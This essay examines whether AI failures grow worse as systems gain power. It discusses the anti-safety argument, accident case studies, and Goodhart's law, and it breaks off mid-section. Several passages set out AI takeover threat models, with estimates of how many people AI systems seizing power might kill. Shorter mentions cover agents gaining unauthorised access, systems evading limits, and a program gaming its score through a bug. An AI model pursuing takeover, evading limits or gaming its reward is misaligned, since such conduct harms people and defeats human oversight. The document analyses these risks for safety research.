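# Do catastrophes get worse as AI systems grow more powerful? The severity assumption and its limits

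## The argument that delaying the first failure makes it worse

The severity assumption is the claim that the more powerful an artificial intelligence (AI) system is when it first fails, the more harm the failure does. Some people who worry about existential risk from AI (the risk that it could cause human extinction or a loss as final) openly rely on this assumption. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, sorts the speakers' reasoning into chains of claims. Four chains, from three speakers, include the claim that the damage a system can do when it fails grows with its capability, so that "civilization-scale AI leads to civilization-scale catastrophe". Other pessimistic arguments were more common in the same debates. For instance, ten speakers argued that self-improving AI would escape human control.

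Three philosophers have used the severity assumption to argue that safety efforts can do harm, although at first sight it is a reason to spend more on them. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that if an AI system is bound to fail eventually, and its failure will be worse the more powerful it has become, then a safety measure that only postpones the failure while the system's power grows will make matters worse. They call this the anti-safety argument. In the abstract of the journal version, published in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) conclude that under these assumptions safety efforts have negative expected utility, meaning that on average they do more harm than good.

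The three present the argument as a paradox, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they want to know which step to reject. They do not ask anyone to abandon safety research because of it. They also report that the argument held up better than they expected when they weakened its assumptions, which they found "somewhat disturbing".

### Power, failure and harm

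A system's power is how much it can change in the world, given its skill, its access and the authority people have given it. Skill alone is a poor guide to power. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a future in which millions of AI systems, none smarter than a person, control large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons. Those systems could threaten human survival because of how many there are and what they control. A brilliant system with no connection to anything outside its own computer would have less power.

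Failure needs a stricter definition, because AI systems go wrong every day without hurting anyone. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They add that the argument works with various other definitions, but they call the choice "delicate". On this definition, the first failure is the earliest such event, so a faulty AI system that killed a hundred people would not count. Severity is how bad a failure is on some stated measure, such as deaths, suffering or the loss of a good future.

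The most severe catastrophe on the scale is an existential one, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the idea into wide use, sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, because the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from it.

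Later writers have kept the core of this definition but disagreed about the details. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Bostrom's. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether a definition should refer to lost potential or lost expected value, meaning roughly how good the future could still be or how good one should expect it to be. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but let people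 run their own lives.

The last basic term is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of causing a failure that kills 10,000 people, a 1% chance of causing one that kills a million, and otherwise does no harm. The more likely failure contributes 5,000 expected deaths and the rarer one 10,000, so the rarer failure accounts for two thirds of the total. This is why people who use expected harm pay so much attention to unlikely disasters.

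The probabilities in such a sum are somebody's best estimates. Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but it was still an existential risk in the sense that matters for a decision, because the people deciding did not yet know that. Every use of "expect" in the anti-safety argument likewise relies on best estimates. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a sceptic might refuse to assign probabilities to such distant events at all, but they leave that reply for others to develop.

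### Why the first failure has a special place

People have mostly learned to manage danger by trial and error. Bostrom's examples are dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, the Bhopal chemical disaster, the Chernobyl reactor accident and two world wars. Each of these left survivors who could change their habits, laws or machines. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to do so. Bostrom therefore concludes that this reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", is unworkable for existential risks. People would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before any such disaster had occurred.

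Almost by definition, nobody learns from an existential failure, but it is easy to conclude too much from this. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, agrees with the point but observes that it need not be worrying in itself, since the failure may be very improbable. A small, novel experiment beside a supervolcano also has to go right the first time, but if there is excellent evidence that it cannot set off an eruption, the lack of a second chance is no reason to cancel it. Carlsmith adds that people can still learn from failures that are not existential. For example, they might catch an AI system attempting to seize control and study what it did.

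In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, restates the case for worry with examples from engineering. One is the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. Its designers had foreseen the need for remote repairs, but the fault happened to disable the means of making them. Yudkowsky grants that earlier experience helps but argues that it may not help enough. Several readers who replied to him thought the real disagreement was over how much people can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, and that stories about space probes could not settle it.

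In the anti-safety argument, the first failure matters for a different reason: a safety measure can delay it. Bostrom's point does not apply to a failure at the threshold of 10,000 deaths, because almost everyone would still be alive to respond. Cappelen and colleagues picture AI development as a continuing process in which the danger rises, and they contrast this with Yudkowsky's picture, in which a dangerous system emerges suddenly. If the danger is rising, the longer the first failure is postponed, the more powerful the system will be when it fails. If the delay is long enough, a survivable failure may be replaced by one that is not survivable, and Bostrom's point would then apply.

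### The climber and her chalk

Cappelen and colleagues begin with the example of a climber starting up a rock face. An onlooker is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks him for some chalk. Chalk is a safety device in the sense that it improves her grip and makes each move less likely to end in a fall, but it will not get her to the top. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she takes the chalk, she will fall from higher up and may well die.

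They say the onlooker should keep the chalk to himself. He is sure that the climber will fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that the chalk will make her fall from higher up. Given those certainties, giving her the chalk does harm and brings no benefit to weigh against it. Chalk usually makes climbing safer by keeping the climber on the rock for longer, but here the extra time only lets her climb higher before she falls.

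The climber's case involves a kind of failure (her fall), a quantity that can be larger or smaller when the failure comes (her height) and a safety measure (the chalk). For AI, these are a safety failure, the system's power and whatever measure a developer is considering. Cappelen and colleagues call any case of this kind a Simple Anti-Safety Situation if people are sure of three things: the failure will occur, things will be worse the larger the quantity is when it first occurs, and the measure will make the quantity larger at that moment. In such a situation, the measure is a mistake.

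The argument holds however slightly harm rises with height, provided that it does rise and that the chalk brings no benefit. The onlooker may not know whether the climber would otherwise fall from five feet or from fifteen, but in either case the chalk adds height, and the added height adds harm. An act that makes the outcome worse in every possible case also makes it worse on average, whatever probabilities one assigns to the cases.

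### The version with probabilities

Nobody can justifiably be that certain about AI, so Cappelen and colleagues make the outcome of the climber's fall less certain too. They add spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, so that the damage depends on where she lands as well as how far she falls. A high fall may now do less harm than a low one, if she lands on a pillow. A fatal fall might also move her mother to save hundreds of other climbers, which a broken ankle would not have done. Similarly, a powerful AI system might help people build better defences, so that its failure does less damage than a weaker system's would. They argue that giving the climber chalk is still a mistake so long as a high fall does more harm in expectation. The revised argument has four premises, which for AI are roughly as follows.

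1. **Certain Failure.** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse.** The greater the power we expect AI to have at its first failure, the worse a world we should expect.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to have more power at its first failure if we provide safety than if we do not.
4. **Common Decency.** We should not do a thing if we expect matters to go worse for our doing it.

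Providing safety raises the power we expect the system to have when it first fails (Comparison). Whatever raises that expected power also makes the expected state of the world worse (Getting Worse). So we expect things to go worse if we provide safety, and therefore we should not provide it (Common Decency).

In an invented example, a system without a certain safety measure will fail early, at a level of power where the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. With the measure, there is a 30 per cent chance that the system still fails at that stage and a 70 per cent chance that it lasts until a later stage, where the expected toll is 200,000. The expected toll with the measure is therefore 0.3 × 20,000 + 0.7 × 200,000 = 146,000 deaths. The measure probably prevents the early failure, but it multiplies the expected deaths by more than seven.

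This calculation depends on Certain Failure. Because failure is certain on both branches, the probabilities in each add up to one, and the measure can only shift the failure from one stage to another. If the measure could also lower the chance that a failure ever happens, we would have to weigh a worse failure against a less likely one, and the answer would depend on the figures.

Common Decency is the least controversial of the four premises, but some moral philosophers would question it. They hold that a person should keep a promise even if she now expects the result to be bad. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the premise may not hold in every case, but they think it "a bit desperate" to escape the argument this way. That seems right, because AI safety work needs a better defense than that somebody promised to do it.

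### Ranking by height and ranking by harm

The second premise, Getting Worse, has to mean more than that more powerful AI systems do more damage when they fail, because that alone is not enough for the conclusion.

Suppose a climber is choosing between two routes, and the damage from a fall equals the square of its height in metres. On the first route she will certainly fall from 10 metres, so the damage is 100. On the second she is equally likely to fall from 1 metre or from 17 metres. The expected height of her fall is then 9 metres, but the expected damage is 145, the average of 1 and 289. So even though every extra metre makes a fall worse, the route with the lower expected height has the greater expected damage.

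Cappelen and colleagues close this gap in a footnote, with a "careful version" of the premise. It requires that ranking actions by the expected height of the first fall give the same order as ranking them by how bad we expect the world to be. The argument is then valid, but it depends almost entirely on this premise, which comes close to asserting that, of the actions under consideration, the one with the higher expected fall is worse.

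The two rankings must agree if damage rises in a straight line with height, because expected damage then depends only on expected height. They must also agree if one action makes every possible fall at least as high as the other action would, which fairly describes the chalk. Whether anything similar holds for AI is an open question, and Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which it would not. They point out that attempts to limit the damage of a failure might leave the average time of failure unchanged but spread the possible times more widely, making very early and very late failures both more likely. If damage climbs steeply with time, the late failures add more damage than the early ones avoid, so expected damage rises even though the average delay does not.

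As the same footnote also shows, the careful version concerns how bad the world will be overall, while the severity assumption concerns only how bad the failure will be. These can differ whenever an action has consequences besides the first failure, such as benefits that arrive before it, lessons that people draw from it, or other failures that come after it. In the story of the climber's mother, the daughter's fall is worse from the greater height, but the world may still be better. One can therefore accept the severity assumption, that a more powerful AI system would do more harm when it failed, and still deny that Getting Worse is true.

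### Which safety measures the argument spares

The argument casts doubt on a precaution only when the precaution helps the dangerous thing grow. If it counted against all precautions, it would refute itself. Cappelen and colleagues say it does not count against sterilising surgical instruments, labelling medicines, or locking the front door. Sterilising a scalpel does not make it more dangerous over the years, and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful, so neither Getting Worse nor Comparison is very plausible in such cases.

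Aircraft are a harder case. Maintenance checklists do not obviously increase the harm of a future crash, but perhaps they helped to make larger aircraft possible, and a larger aircraft kills more people when it crashes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the harm of an occasional crash, and that one might well feel differently if engineers were working towards a vehicle for millions of passengers. This answer is sensible, but it defends the checklists by weighing a technology's benefits against the harm of its failures, and the philosophers call the same weighing speculative and dangerous when defenders of AI try it. They may be right that the two cases differ, since no air crash could end civilisation. Even so, that difference lies in the size of the stakes, which is not part of the argument's basic form. They leave open the case of nuclear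 safety, which seems to fall outside the argument unless one accident can trigger others.

The argument depends on AI systems growing more powerful, so it doesn't count against a measure that stops the growth. When the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues was posted on a forum, one commenter complained that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates propose, which is to pause or halt AI development. The complaint is fair about the paper's emphasis, but it doesn't refute the argument. A pause is more like persuading the climber to stay at four feet than like giving him chalk, and the paper itself mentions a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies its conclusion might support. Another commenter asked whether the argument simply assumes its conclusion. The premises of any valid argument together contain its conclusion, so the question is whether a person could have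 reason to believe each premise before drawing the conclusion. That seems possible for Certain Failure and Comparison, but there is more reason for suspicion about Getting Worse in its careful form. A third reader, who works on methods for giving AI systems the right goals, said that his own proposals were open to the criticism and that he had worried about it privately.

### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

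Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues sort the likely replies into three kinds and allow that a person might give some credence to each.

Optimism is the view that Certain Failure is false because safety measures can improve faster than the danger grows, so a failure need never come. Mitigation is the view that a failure will come but Getting Worse is false, because people can limit the damage, as a net under the cliff would make a high fall harmless. According to the paper, both replies face the same three obstacles. Safety measures have to work through fallible people and devices (Bottlenecking). The last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest, while causing damage takes no precision (the Perfection Barrier). And even if protection and danger stay evenly matched on average, chance will eventually let danger exceed protection, and the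 later this happens, the worse the results will be (Equilibrium Fluctuation).

Holism is the view that we should judge safety measures by everything that follows, rather than by the first failure. Holists agree that these measures make the first failure worse. Some expect people to learn from a serious early failure. Others think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a terrible failure at the end. A third group believes that the worst is coming regardless, but that preventing lesser disasters on the way is still worthwhile.

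Cappelen and colleagues give an example of this last kind. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Nothing can save the town or the city, but someone can save the village. If she does, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Judged by that attack alone, she should let the village be destroyed, even though saving it would reduce the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000.

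Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as a challenge to the Comparison premise, but the terrorist case does not fit that description. Comparison says that safety makes the first event bigger, and saving the village does raise the first toll from 2,000 to 30,000. The example instead conflicts with the careful version of Getting Worse, which requires the ranking of actions by their first event to match their ranking overall. Here the action with the worse first attack is better overall. Cappelen and colleagues say almost exactly this when they describe the example. They object to applying it to AI because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever anyone does, and because preventing small accidents might bring the final one closer by making AI look like a safe investment.

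Mitigation and Holism both bear on the second premise. According to Mitigation, a failure at higher power need not do more damage. According to Holism, even if it does, the damage from the first failure doesn't determine how the world as a whole will go.

### The height at which a fall is fatal

Getting Worse can also fail if severity has a maximum. In a footnote to the climber's story, Cappelen and colleagues concede that once she is high enough for a fall to kill her, "the fall won't get any worse the higher she climbs". From that height up, the premise that a higher fall is a worse fall is false.

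Another footnote adds to the difficulty by defining failure for the climber as a fall to the ground that results in death. On that definition, every failure is already as severe as it can be, and a four-foot drop that breaks a few bones is not a failure. The case for withholding the chalk depends on the looser definition used at the start of the story, which also counts a minor fall as a failure, and a much less severe one. This may be part of why the paper calls the choice of definition delicate.

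They doubt that the concession applies to AI. They write that it is "not clear that there's a maximum damage", because an AI system that could kill everyone might instead enslave people and torture them for eternity. Even if there is a maximum, they say the argument still applies up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

That fallback is a bigger concession than its place in a footnote suggests. If the climber is below the height at which a fall would kill her, chalk lets her climb higher and suffer something worse than broken bones when she falls. Once she is above that height, a fall would kill her with or without chalk, so she loses nothing by using it and may gain some time on the rock. The argument therefore depends on how high she is now and how far the chalk would take her. Is there a level of power beyond which an AI system's failure can get no worse? If so, does it still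 do harm to postpone the failure of a system that has already reached that level?

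## Why a more powerful system might do more harm when it fails

The anti-safety argument depends on harm increasing with power over at least part of the range, whether or not harm has a maximum. A climber who falls further is hurt more because they hit the ground harder, but no mechanism that simple links an AI system's power to the harm it does when it fails.

If power is how much a system can change in the world, then a more powerful system can do more damage almost by definition, since damage is a kind of change. But this is about the most harm a system could do, and Getting Worse is about the harm people should expect. For example, a system that could black out a whole country may only send out some incorrect bills when it goes wrong.

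### What sets the size of an accident

A system's power has several parts. Skill is how well the system can work out what to do. Access is what it can reach, such as a bank account, a valve or another computer. Authority is what people let it do without asking them first. Speed and the number of copies multiply the effect of all three.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the severity of a catastrophe depends on an AI system's autonomy, its access to the outside world, its persistence, the safeguards around it and people's capacity to recover, as well as its capability. They add that a fairly limited system can be hard to control if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. The number of systems also matters. In the Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that millions of AI systems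 no smarter than a person could prevail over humanity if they acted together.

For the AI of a few years ago, the harm a failure could do depended mostly on the system's access and authority. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that such systems could do harm only through the things people had put under their control. They estimate the maximum damage by imagining, for each of those things, that a human adversary has seized it and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The estimate does not depend on the AI system's own skill. They expect real accidents to do much less harm, because most failures involve no malice.

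Even the maximum harm is hard to judge. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls a nuclear plant's cooling. One analyst might expect its failure to lose the plant only a day's production, because a backup would take over. Another might allow for the backup failing too, and expect the loss of the reactor core. A third might notice that the containment could also fail, harming millions of people. The maximum can be hard to judge for household appliances too. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that someone in full control of a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, then learned that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

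Williams and Yampolskiy separately rate the energy that a system produces or can draw on. Household appliances and computers rate low, transport and mining medium, and nuclear power and space travel high. They combine this rating with the "knowledge gap", which is large when people widely use a technology they don't understand well. A high-energy technology can do great harm to bystanders even when people understand it, and when they understand it poorly, it can be catastrophic and harm future generations. But Williams and Yampolskiy also think that accidents become rarer and milder as a technology matures, because people understand it better. If understanding of AI grew quickly enough, its accidents might also become rarer and milder, even as it grew more powerful.

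### Simple programs and large losses

Energy is only a rough guide, because a computer can do great damage while using very little of it. On 1 August 2012 an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a small mistake. A technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones, and it should have stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count without retesting the program, which now sent orders indefinitely.

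The server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's program had almost no skill. The loss was so large because the program was fast, had a direct connection to the exchanges and could trade without anyone's approval. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when that limit was passed. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. The number of copies may have mattered too, since only one server in eight was running the old program.

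A similarly simple system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to 346 deaths. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, by a fixed amount each time, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several movements, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the elevator, the smaller surface they move with the control column.

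Few people outside Boeing understood how much authority the software had. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a review by aviation authorities, which found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made American regulators aware of the limits of that authority. The committee also found that Boeing had not told regulators about a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic".

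Boeing fixed MCAS by making it compare two sensors instead of relying on one, letting it act only once each time the nose rose too high, and limiting how far it could move the stabiliser. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a trade press article, stresses how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless.

These changes show that skill and authority are separate. Comparing two sensors makes the software slightly more skilful, so a single faulty sensor can no longer set it off. Limiting how far it can move the stabiliser reduces its authority, which also makes it safer. More skill can therefore reduce harm if authority stays the same. But people tend to give a more skilful system more to do, and they may also watch it less closely. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as automation increases, operators pay less attention, understand the system less well and find it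 harder to take over when it fails.

Neither of these programs was what people now usually call AI, and neither accident came near the threshold of 10,000 deaths. The accidents are good evidence that access, speed and authority can magnify the harm from a trivial fault, but much weaker evidence about systems that could threaten a civilisation.

### Skilful programs and small losses

Some skilful programs have failed without hurting anyone. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a 2018 program that was meant to get a high score in a video game. It found a bug that raised its score far beyond what a player could normally reach, and stopped making progress in the game. This did no harm because the program controlled nothing else, but they point out that a similar trick would be dangerous in a self-driving car or a factory.

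A skilled system can also gain access that nobody gave it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. Williams and Yampolskiy make an exception for a future AI with general intelligence because they think it could break out of most forms of confinement. Such a system's skill, access and authority would tend to grow together, so it would be more reasonable to expect greater skill to lead to worse failures.

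Accident records might show whether severity rises with power, but the count by Williams and Yampolskiy does not settle the question because it did not compare the harm in each case with the power of the system. They took the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and sorted them by cause. Eight involved some malicious intent, and the AI itself could be regarded as the malicious party in only two of those. Comparing harm with power would require a measure of power that covers very different systems and a fair sample of small failures, which people have less reason to report. Even then, every case would come from the lower part of the curve relating severity to power.

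### Damage needs no fine aim

Cappelen and colleagues give a more general reason, the Perfection Barrier, for expecting danger to grow. They compare safety to hitting a small target with a dart. If the bullseye takes up a tenth of the board, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times harder again. A powerful system doesn't need such accuracy to do damage, because it will break a great deal even if it acts at random.

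They use this comparison mainly to show that safety will struggle to keep up with danger, but it also supports Getting Worse. If a system can do harm without a plan, the harm should grow with the force behind its actions. Knight's program, which had no plan, fits this well.

The comparison works less well for the worst outcomes, because killing everyone is a small target too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Random damage would probably leave survivors somewhere, unless it changed conditions over the whole planet. The comparison is therefore a better reason to expect rising harm among survivable disasters than to expect the rise to continue as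 far as extinction. A system might also cause damage by pursuing a badly chosen measure of success very effectively (the problem associated with Goodhart's law), in which case its skill would help make the failure worse.

### When a stronger system might kill fewer people

Severity might also fall at some points as systems grow more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger system could help people build better defences, but reply that the same abilities could just as easily do harm. Less obviously, a strong system could take control of the world without needing to kill many people.

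In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people would die if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then living would die, in expectation, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but they are useful here because he separates the possible causes of death, and power affects them differently.

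One cause of deaths is the struggle for control, since killing large numbers of people might help AI systems win or stay in charge. Failed attempts to take control could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks weaker systems would probably kill a larger share of the population, because they would be less sure of winning without doing so. He guesses that the struggle would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, excluding cases where industrial growth kills everyone.

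The other main cause is industrial growth. Machines that expanded without restraint might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Only very powerful systems could do this, so here more power means more danger. But Greenblatt argues that such systems could keep people alive with very little effort. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A slight concern for people, or a deal with some other party that wanted them to survive, might therefore be enough to save them. He gives about a 70% chance that a small motive of this kind exists and is sufficient. He thinks it much less likely that AI systems would actively want to kill people.

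One reader objected that a billionth of all reachable resources might still be an entire galaxy, and that a system that cared slightly about people might always prefer some other use for it. Similarly, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's wealth however large the total. It is an open question whether AI systems would care in this way, and Greenblatt later became less optimistic. He had first estimated about a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of humanity, and he later estimated about a 35% chance that it would kill more than half.

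Another reader expected more deaths but agreed that a more powerful AI might kill fewer people. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival systems, so it would gain a lot by killing people early. An overwhelmingly strong one could safely leave them alone. Greenblatt answered that even the weaker system might do better to gain control gradually, since mass killing would provoke a stronger response.

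Levin replied to these estimates in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), arguing that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He says armies, hospitals and power grids keep losses down until they collapse, and then losses rise suddenly. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill a middling share. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of the population and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases in which a few people survive in something like a zoo. These figures seem to include futures without a takeover, since he expects about 89% of people to die if a takeover occurs.

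If Levin is right, the expected severity of a failure depends mostly on the chance that human defences collapse. That chance presumably rises with the strength of the AI, so expected severity could rise smoothly even though hardly any failures would have a moderate death toll. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh consequences calmly, because current models defy people mostly during lapses into confused or malicious behaviour. A system in that state might not spare people even if it would give up little by doing so.

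These guesses do not establish that the curve falls, but they make it hard to assume that it rises everywhere. If a system that could barely seize power would kill more people than one that could do so easily, then delaying a takeover until systems could seize power easily would save lives. But Greenblatt notes that the survivors would still have lost control, and that the future would probably be much less good. A nonviolent takeover would cause far fewer deaths than a violent one, but may be almost as bad for humanity's prospects.

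### Pillows, nets and handles

The second reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider is mitigation, which lowers the severity curve, just as pillows at the foot of the cliff make the climber's fall less harmful. For AI, they mention work on containing systems and making them safe to interrupt.

Even if mitigation reduces the harm at every level of power, more powerful systems can still do more harm when they fail. Cappelen and colleagues point out that mitigation might also delay the failure. In the earlier invented example, an early failure would kill 20,000 people and a later one 200,000. If a measure halved the harm at every level of power but also delayed the failure to the later stage, 100,000 people would die instead of 20,000. The measure would have to reduce the harm by nine tenths to keep the death toll at 20,000.

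Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be worthwhile, such as developing an antiviral drug if an AI system is going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow. But they doubt that mitigation could do much about a final catastrophe, because it would depend on the same fallible people and devices as prevention and would have to reverse damage that was already spreading. They compare this to cancelling a ripple in a pond, which takes extraordinary precision, while making one only takes throwing in a rock. They add that deaths can't be reversed at all.

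The pond is a good comparison for cleaning up after a disaster, but limits on authority are more like a net under a cliff, which is in place beforehand and stops a fall from doing its damage. These limits can be quite crude. An automatic stop at Knight's $2 million limit would not have required anyone to understand the faulty program, and the limit on the 737 MAX's stabiliser works whatever the reason for the false reading. However, a highly skilful AI system might look for a way round a limit, which neither of those programs could do. The case for Mitigation therefore depends on whether people can set limits that still hold against the system they are meant to restrain.

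Cappelen and colleagues concede the most in the case of handles fixed to the cliff. Handles make climbing easier, so the climber gets higher before she falls, but she can also grab them on the way down and slow herself. They agree that her expected injury may then be smaller even though she falls from higher up, and that climbing with handles "could be a great idea". Greater height no longer goes with greater harm, so the careful version of Getting Worse is false in this case. The anti-safety argument would not apply to an AI safety measure that worked like this, even if failure were certain.

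### Harm that builds up gradually

Each failure discussed so far involves one system at one moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether an existential catastrophe has to happen this way. In the usual picture, which she calls decisive, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In her alternative, the accumulative picture, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions might include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use of AI, and damage to political and economic stability. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

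If a catastrophe accumulates from many disruptions, it may be impossible to say how powerful "the system" was when it failed. Many systems would have contributed, perhaps none of them very powerful, and no single disruption would have to kill 10,000 people. The final shock might not come from AI. Its severity would depend largely on how fragile society had already become, so society could survive a shock in one decade that would be fatal in another.

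If society becomes more fragile as it relies more on AI, a later failure could do more harm even if the system that failed was no more powerful. Delay would then be dangerous for a reason that Cappelen and colleagues do not give, which would support the anti-safety argument. But early failures are also among the disruptions that Kasirzadeh has in mind. A climber who breaks her ankle near the ground may recover completely before her next attempt, but if a society does not recover, each early accident that people allow makes the next one more dangerous.

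## Goodhart's law and the harm done by strong optimisation

A system's skill can make a failure worse if the system applies that skill to the wrong goal. People can rarely write down everything they want, so they train or instruct an AI system to maximise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. For example, a video service may want its viewers to spend their time well, but it can only measure how long they watch. If the proxy and the goal diverge when a system strongly optimises the proxy, a better optimiser will do more damage, even without malice or clumsiness. That would be a reason to believe Getting Worse.

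Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody tries to use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind the law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of them, which come to roughly this:

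- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for noise. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Good answers are often long because they are informative, but padding an answer does not improve it.
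- *Adversarial*: somebody games the proxy. A player who knows that the scouts select for height can put lifts in his shoes.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats regressional failures as the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can correct for the noise. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since a system's behaviour may change sharply as it grows more powerful. Adversarial failures require a skilful opponent, and a capable AI system could be one.

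### Stalled gains, net harm and unlimited harm

People who cite Goodhart's law as a reason to fear powerful AI may mean any of three claims. The mildest is that optimising the proxy harder eventually brings no lasting gain on the true goal (stalled gains). A stronger claim is that results on the true goal end up worse than before any optimisation (net harm). The strongest is that those results get worse without limit (unlimited harm).

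Suppose the health of a hospital's patients is at 50 on some scale. Managers start rewarding short waiting times, and health soon rises to 70. If gains stall, health stays at 70 or slips back towards 50. If there is net harm, it falls below 50. If the harm is unlimited, it keeps falling for as long as the managers keep pushing for shorter waits. Even after a fall from 70 to 55, the patients would be better off than at the start. A failure that kills 10,000 people leaves the world worse than it was, so stalled gains alone cannot cause such a failure.

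### Errors with short and long tails

Several theorists have tried to work out when each of these things happens. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write an option's measured score as its true score plus an error, M = G + ξ. They model stronger optimisation as choosing from a smaller fraction of top-scoring options by that measure, such as the top 1% instead of the top 10%.

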